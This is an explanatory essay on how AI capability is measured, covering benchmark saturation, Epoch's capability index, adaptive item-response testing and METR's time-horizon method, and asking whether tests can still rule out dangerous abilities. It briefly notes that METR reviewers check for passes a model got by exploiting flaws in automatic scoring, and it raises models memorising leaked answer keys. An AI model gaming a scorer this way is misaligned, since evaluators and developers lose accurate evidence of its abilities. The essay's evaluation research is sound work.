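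The result depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. Suppose the best model gets 90% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 88%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is 0.44 percentage points, so R is 4.5 and S is almost zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis, so they treat 10,000 questions as 100. The standard error becomes 4.4 points, R falls to 0.45 and S rises to 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated.

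When they used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. We can therefore trust their ranking more than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index also tests only the first of the two conditions, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% would get an S of 1, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

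### What keeps a benchmark useful for longer

Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Some of this is built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a larger R. But longer tests also have a real advantage, because they can detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of a similar age. Two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models after years of use. Other precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks that require written answers did no better than multiple-choice ones, and those in several languages looked more durable mainly because they were newer. Keeping questions secret did not seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to show much.

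A benchmark's age was only weakly related to whether it was saturated. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. New benchmarks can saturate almost immediately if they are designed to test models that are about to improve.

Errors in the answer key can also make a benchmark saturate below 100%. If 50 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Systems at 93% and 94% are then close to the maximum for correct answers, even though they may appear to have room to improve. A score of 97% is more worrying, because the system must have given the same wrong answer as the key at least 20 times and may have memorised a leaked copy of it.

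Such errors are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including contamination and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. They cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks models often fail have automatic checks that reject working solutions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and could not get enough information about the other four.

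### Joining an old benchmark to a new one

Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, which leaves old and new models with scores on different tests. Psychologists solve the same problem by linking the tests' scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for linking AI benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

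The method treats a whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a single question:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, this is the Rasch formula from the first section, with a percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer.

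Solving the equation for capability turns a score into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

On a benchmark with slope 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts another model 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

Now suppose there are two benchmarks, both with slope 1, and three models. Only model Y has taken both.

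| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | – |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | – | 73% |

We can set the old benchmark's difficulty at 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. X is then at −1 and Y at 2. Y's 27% on the new benchmark puts Y 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. Z is 1 unit above that, at 4. X and Z have never taken the same test, but the calculation puts them 5 units apart. It also predicts that Z would score about 98% on the old benchmark and X about 2% on the new one, so neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap well.

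Everything above Y on this scale depends on Y's two scores. If Y's developers had trained it on tasks like those in the new benchmark and Y had scored 50% on it, the new benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 2 and Z's estimated capability would be 3. The link is also weak if Y scores near a benchmark's ceiling. A score of 98% on the old benchmark would put Y at 3.9 and a score of 99% would put it at 4.6, so one percentage point would move both Y and Z by 0.7 units. Near 50%, a percentage point moves them by only 0.04. This is one reason to use many linking models with middling scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a related rule and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

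Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit these scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

A benchmark's slope shows how wide a range of models it can measure. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids, and WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks. The last two rows of the table below apply the formula to more capable models.

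| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty much better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. By an ECI of 169, scores on ARC-AGI are almost at the maximum, while WeirdML still shows a gap of about four points between 169 and 174.

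The method gives some benchmarks too much influence. It uses only each benchmark's average score, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding any information. Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

### The top of the index in late 2026

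Epoch AI chose the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The numbers have no meaning on their own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, but an ECI of 130 isn't equivalent to an IQ of 130, because an ECI score isn't a rank in any population. The scale also has no maximum.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch had earlier put Astra at 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). An unchanged model's score can still move, because Epoch estimates all scores together and new results for one model affect the others. Epoch also changed its statistical method that autumn, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by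 only about one point on average.

The table gives 90% intervals from Epoch AI for four models, calculated before the change of method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

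The uncertainty is smallest near 150 and grows in both directions. GPT-5 is at exactly 150 by definition, so the score of a similar model can vary only a little. The score of a model far from both reference points is also affected by any error in the size of a point. There are probably also too few benchmarks hard enough to place the best models precisely. Epoch's figures are more realistic in this respect than Pearson's extended IQ norms, which had intervals just as narrow at 210 as at 160.

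Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, because an error in a shared benchmark can move both scores in the same direction. The new method accounts for this by estimating the chance that one model is more capable than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison as one reason for the change. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

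A single number also hides differences between kinds of task. When Astra had an overall ECI of 166, it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering. These differences are small compared with the 92-point gap between GPT-4o's working memory and perceptual reasoning on the Wechsler scale, but the benchmarks in the index are more alike than the parts of an IQ test, and developers try to do well on most of them. Ho and colleagues found that one number for each model predicted scores fairly well, explaining about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

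High scores on the index don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Linking can use results from benchmarks that are too easy, but it doesn't make those benchmarks more precise. Above-level testing measured children more precisely by giving them questions they had a reasonable chance of getting wrong. The closest equivalent for AI is to choose each question according to the model's estimated ability.

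Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built such a system from existing results. They used 102 language models' answers on six benchmarks to estimate the difficulty and slope of every question. A new model then takes a test in four steps:

1. The model answers a starting question, which is the same for every model.
2. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far.
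3. It picks the unused question that would give the most information at that ability.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches a set number of questions, or until the standard error is small enough.

The information from a question is a²P(1−P), where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is the question's slope, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. Suppose the current estimate of a model's ability is 1. A question with difficulty 1 and slope 1 gives 0.25, while one with difficulty 3 and slope 1 gives only 0.10. But a question with difficulty 2 and slope 2 gives 0.42, so the program would choose it even though its difficulty is above the model's estimated ability.

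This rule also avoids most questions whose answer key is wrong. Strong models do no better on such questions than weak ones, and often do worse, so these questions have low slopes. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, a random sample of 100 questions contained 0.75 known errors on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive tests.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, using copies saved at many points during training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 10 random questions and ordinary percentage scores, the predictions were off by 20 places on average, compared with 10 places for 10 adaptive questions. With 500 questions, the average errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places, so choosing questions well matters most when a test is short.

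The method also detected improvement on a benchmark that seemed saturated. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible way to continue a short passage, one model's percentage score barely changed over the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability on the adaptive test kept rising. The benchmark still had enough hard questions to show the improvement, but averaging them with the many easy ones had hidden it.

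Like the digital SAT, an adaptive benchmark is limited by the questions in its pool. If none of the 102 models solved certain questions, the program gives them all the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. A stronger model would quickly reach these questions, and the scale could not show how difficult a question it could solve. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with results from new models. They tested mostly small, openly available models, so their experiments don't show how well the method works for today's best systems.

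*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has since applied the same procedure to tests of whether models behave safely, where running every question can be expensive.

### How much a gap on the scale means

Epoch calls the ECI linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Many claims about the speed of AI progress depend on something like this being true. If a point represents less improvement at the top of the scale than in the middle, progress could be slowing even while scores rise steadily.

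The objection is that the curve Epoch assumes largely determines the sizes of the gaps. IQ has the same weakness. The step from 115 to 130 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists fit people's ranks to a normal curve. Nobody has measured intelligence separately and found the two steps to be equal.

The table shows what different curves imply about the same scores on one benchmark. The gap between 27% and 50% counts as 1 in each row. All four curves rise from 0% to 100%, but the last two are lopsided.

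| Assumed curve | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lopsided, approaching 100% quickly | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Lopsided, approaching 100% slowly | 1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The earlier finding that models scoring 88% and 27% are 3 units apart therefore depends on using the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. Depending on the curve, the step from 88% to 99% could be as large as the step from 27% to 50%, or four times as large.

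Using many benchmarks helps because one curve has to fit all of them. If two models are 3 units apart on an easy benchmark, they should also be 3 units apart on a hard one. But this check works only if the benchmarks share a curve, and there is no strong reason why they should. For example, a benchmark might have half its questions at difficulty 0 and the other half at difficulty 6. As a model's ability rises from 2 to 4, its score rises only from 45% to 55%, because it already gets most of the easy questions right and still gets most of the hard ones wrong. On a logistic curve with slope 1, that rise would count as 0.4 units instead of 2. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores show only the order of the models.

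The choice of benchmarks is a separate problem. Benchmarks are designed to test current models, and Epoch prefers ones that are not yet saturated, so the benchmarks behind the index change as models do. Epoch finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. But about half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in August 2024 or later, and many of them test mathematics, programming or long tasks, which suit reasoning models. If newer benchmarks favor the newer models' strengths, the index will overstate how much faster general ability is rising. For example, Astra's overall score would probably go up if Epoch added several mathematics benchmarks and none on software,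 even if the model stayed the same.

Many uses of the index don't depend on the exact curve. Any curve that rises with capability keeps models in the same order on a single benchmark, and models that are far apart on the index will stay in order under almost any reasonable curve. Most statements about which model is probably better also don't depend on the exact curve, and they are all someone needs to choose between two models.

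Conclusions about broad trends are also fairly safe. GPT-5 came out about 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher, a rate of about 18 points a year. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, a rate of about 19 points a year. If each point above 150 represented only three-quarters as much progress as a point below it, the second rate would fall to 14. If it represented a third more, the second rate would rise to 25. The index therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down between the two periods, but the best models were improving quickly under any of these assumptions.

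The increase from 6 to 14 points a year is harder to explain as an artifact of the scale. The first reasoning models scored about 137, so points above that level would have to represent less than 43% as much progress as points below it. A different curve alone would probably not change the scale that much, because the index links models largely through middling scores, where the curves differ least. The new benchmarks could account for part of the increase. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their own data, estimating that progress was almost twice as fast after April 2024. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

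A scale with perfectly equal intervals would still measure only benchmark performance. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate as the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

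## METR's time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. Most people can picture a two-hour task more easily than an ECI of 150, and METR's plot of horizons against release dates became one of the best-known charts of AI progress. But in April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete because METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do.

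### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time-horizon method with 170 tasks. Most METR tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security, and they range from looking up a fact to completing a project that takes more than a working day.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's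 estimate.

Each model gets the same instructions and tries each task about six times. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure, and METR's reviewers look for passes that a model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log(horizon) − log(task length))))

With a slope of 1, this is the Rasch formula from the first section, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the task length in place of difficulty. Item response theory normally estimates a question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers, but METR bases it on how long people take to do the task, before any model has tried it. METR then finds the horizon and slope that best fit the model's passes and failures.

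The table shows the curve for a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, using natural logarithms.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 78% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 32 hours | 16% |

This model's chance of success falls to 80% on tasks that take a person only 12 minutes. METR also publishes this 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks. For the model in the table, the 99% horizon would be about three seconds.

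A model with a 50% chance of success at tasks of a given length rarely passes and fails the same task equally often. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if each attempt were independent and had the chance of success given by METR's type of curve. Rerunning a model on a two-hour task it has failed will therefore often help little.

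### The resemblance to mental age

Like a mental age, a time horizon converts a list of passes and failures into a familiar unit using data from people. Nguyen and Fithian call this approach "capability anchoring" and mention the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example.

A model's time horizon describes how hard a task it can do, measured by how long the task takes people. It isn't the time the model spends working, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also differs from mental age, which matches a child with a group of people. No group of people corresponds to a model with a two-hour horizon. The professionals METR hires can do many tasks much longer than that.

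People can read too much into a mental age or a time horizon. A six-year-old with a mental age of ten is not like a ten-year-old in other ways, and a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything an employee does in a day. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions. The people it times are new to the project, like freelancers, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

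METR's scale has a ceiling, as Terman's did. None of the tasks METR was using in early 2026 took a person more than 30 hours.

### Reaching the longest tasks

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the other 26. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR said it would have to build much longer tasks as models improved.

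The table shows how the new tasks changed the horizons of four models. It also includes Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

| Model | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
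| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% with the new set of tasks, although the model had not changed. METR had originally found that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulties.

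Adding long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise, reducing the upper end of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were too few tasks Opus 4.6 could not do. The set had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five it had never solved.

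Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model METR added to the original chart.

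### How other choices change a 12-hour estimate

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it found a mistake in the calculation and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The program that fitted the curves had included a penalty for steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat.

A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer horizon because it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall to 50% at 16 hours with a slope of 1, and at 29 hours with a slope of 0.7. Results from many tasks of 16 to 30 hours would show which slope was right, but with only a few, the assumed shape of the curve has a large effect on the estimated horizon, as it does on scores in extended IQ norms.

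For the same reason, failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. In a research note, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. The model had failed a few tasks that should have been trivial, and fitting those failures had flattened the whole curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

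The research note also tested other changes to the analysis. The last column gives a rough horizon for Opus 4.6 after each change.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the strongest models' horizons | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a different type of curve | Up to 35% lower | 8 to 12 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 7 hours |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | 10 to 11 hours |
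| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | 5 to 12 hours |

Leaving out the public tasks could expose a model that had memorised their solutions, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Almost all of the drop in the estimate came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Most of them involve making a program perform better, which Opus 4.6 seems especially good at. Including or excluding a few such tasks can therefore change the estimate by almost five hours.

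Most of the changes METR tried shorten Opus 4.6's horizon, so the 12-hour estimate may be too high. But nearly all of the results stay within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and according to the research note, the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical method.

### Errors in the human times

The method treats the length of each task as known, but people differ a lot in how quickly they work. METR estimates in a research note that 80% of individual attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. With four successful attempts, the average should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. Expert estimates are less accurate than a single timed attempt, and only 80% of them are within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its tasks. Among January's tasks of eight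 hours or more, 84% had no usable human times.

Errors in estimating task lengths tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because of regression to the mean. A task is more likely to be among the longest if its estimate is too high. A model that solves it then gets credit for a longer task than the one it completed.

METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. Suppose two professionals finish a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR would record a length of four hours, although a typical professional needs longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This would raise Opus 4.6's horizon to about 15 to 18 hours and could roughly cancel out the correction for errors in the longest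 tasks.

ErnestScribbler also considered the possibility that all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. That alone means Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same number doesn't change the ratio between horizons. If one model has a horizon of two hours and a later one has eight, the horizon has doubled twice. Multiplying the human times by 2.3 changes those horizons to 4.6 and 18.4 hours, which are still two doublings apart.

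Errors that grow with task length could still affect the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster. The harder tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and the real horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

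### Where longer tasks are hardly any harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 26 models and January's 228 tasks. When they allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear, they found that it was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For tasks of that length, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model.

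Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch covers most of the distance between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at an hour in 2025. Some of the growth between those two models reflects smaller gains in ability than the chart suggests. Mental age has a similar problem, since average four- and five-year-olds differ much more than average fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds do.

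Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted models' results on new tasks better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The difference matters less for today's best models. They also found that METR's chart looks almost identical to a chart of each model's ability on a Rasch scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to progress on its tasks even where the number of minutes is misleading.

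These results don't establish how human time relates to difficulty on longer tasks. The relation could flatten again or become steeper somewhere above 30 hours. It is also weak in some other fields. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time humans needed had little relation to whether models succeeded.

### The November update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says that METR added open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

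Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal cites The Information, a technology news site. The length of the tasks these models can finish is doubling about every 110 days. The doubling time measured on January's tasks was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024, so there is no sign here that progress has slowed. At the 110-day rate, going from a 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes a little over six months.

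Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

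These tasks are useful because models still have plenty of room to improve on them. Trends in the results are harder to establish because people have to judge the work and may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

The gap between checkable tasks and everyday work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' ECI scores instead of using direct measurements. The 80% horizon also depends heavily on the type of curve fitted, and METR found in a research note that reasonable alternatives could double it. Doubling METR's figures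 for these models would widen the gap, however, and if the figures were four times too high, the horizons would still be about 8 times as long as OpenAI's and 10 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use the chart to forecast when AI will do a month of ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence that the chart is wrong about the tasks METR tests. METR says horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

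### Why long tasks are expensive

Ronald Hoeflin could try out the Mega Test's hardest puzzles at little cost because thousands of readers worked on them for free, but METR has to pay professionals for every hour. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two people complete each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks.

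Even then, the time estimates would be rough. If people's completion times vary as much on long tasks as METR's research note found on its existing tasks, the average of two attempts would be within a factor of two of the task's true length only about four times in five.

Models also improve while METR is building new tasks. If METR takes nine months to write and time a new set, and the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that horizon will grow almost sixfold in the meantime. A set of tasks that seemed far too hard when METR planned it could be nearly saturated when it is ready.

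The tasks must also have results that a program can check. This is easy when the task is to write a small program that produces the right output. It is much harder when the task is a week of research, where part of the job may be deciding what question to ask. Human judges can mark such work, but that costs more than automatic scoring and introduces disagreements between judges.

Another difficulty is that long tasks often consist of short ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Cotra thinks many large software projects are partly like this. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always has separate parts that different teams can work on. A model that could reliably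 do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to work on projects of almost any length, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out.

Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks would work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require this understanding might take two months. But if longer tasks eventually stop being harder, task length will stop being a good measure of ability, as mental age does in adults. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, instead of one person working alone.

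### Losing the upper bound

AI companies use tests partly to show what their models cannot do. Their safety policies describe abilities that would call for stronger precautions, such as taking over the work of AI researchers. If a model does badly on a test of much easier work, despite a serious effort by the testers to get good results from it, the company has evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the model passes, the test no longer provides that evidence, even though the model may still lack the ability.

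The two Claude models show how quickly this can happen. A policy might require extra precautions unless a model's horizon is clearly below 40 hours. Opus 4.5 would have been exempt, because the top of its interval was about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 would not, because the top of its interval was 66 hours. That upper bound was more than five times as high as Opus 4.5's, although the estimated horizon was only a little over twice as long.

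Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. As the METR researcher's essay explains, it had used them to rule out abilities at a level called ASL-4 in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 got the highest possible results. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. They said no, and Anthropic did not give the model an ASL-4 rating. Their opinion has some value because they used the model in their work. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey as they could a test.

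*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous abilities in the best models by mid-2027. This is plausible for abilities close to what current tests measure, such as programming. It is less certain for work that depends on judgment, where models still show weaknesses on METR's newest tasks. Those weaknesses can support an upper bound on a dangerous ability only if that ability requires the same kind of judgment.

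Researchers can also run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. These studies are closer to real use than benchmarks are, but one on biological weapons took months, and newer models may have come out by the time it finished. METR's earlier method for measuring how much AI speeds up programmers has also become less reliable.

Another option is to let outside experts see a company's internal evidence. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.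 Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge which is right.

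## Measuring AI systems past the best human experts

Julian Stanley could use the SAT to measure twelve-year-olds because adults had written the questions and knew the answers, and many older students had already taken the test. For an AI system that outperforms the best specialists, no group of more capable people exists to write the questions or provide comparison scores. Researchers have tried to work without such a group by collecting the hardest questions specialists can write, making systems compete with each other, setting problems that nobody has solved, and measuring how well systems predict text.

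### Questions that only a few people can answer

The nearest thing to an above-level test is an exam that pools what many specialists know. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published one, Humanity's Last Exam, in January 2025. Nearly a thousand contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, including one about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. The best models scored below 10% at first, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% that November.

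A score on this exam is the percentage of answers that match the key, and each answer in the key depends on one specialist and a few reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and estimated that 29% conflicted with it. The exam's organisers had specialists recheck a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement with about 18% of the answers. One disputed question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key is oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it may not be a gas.

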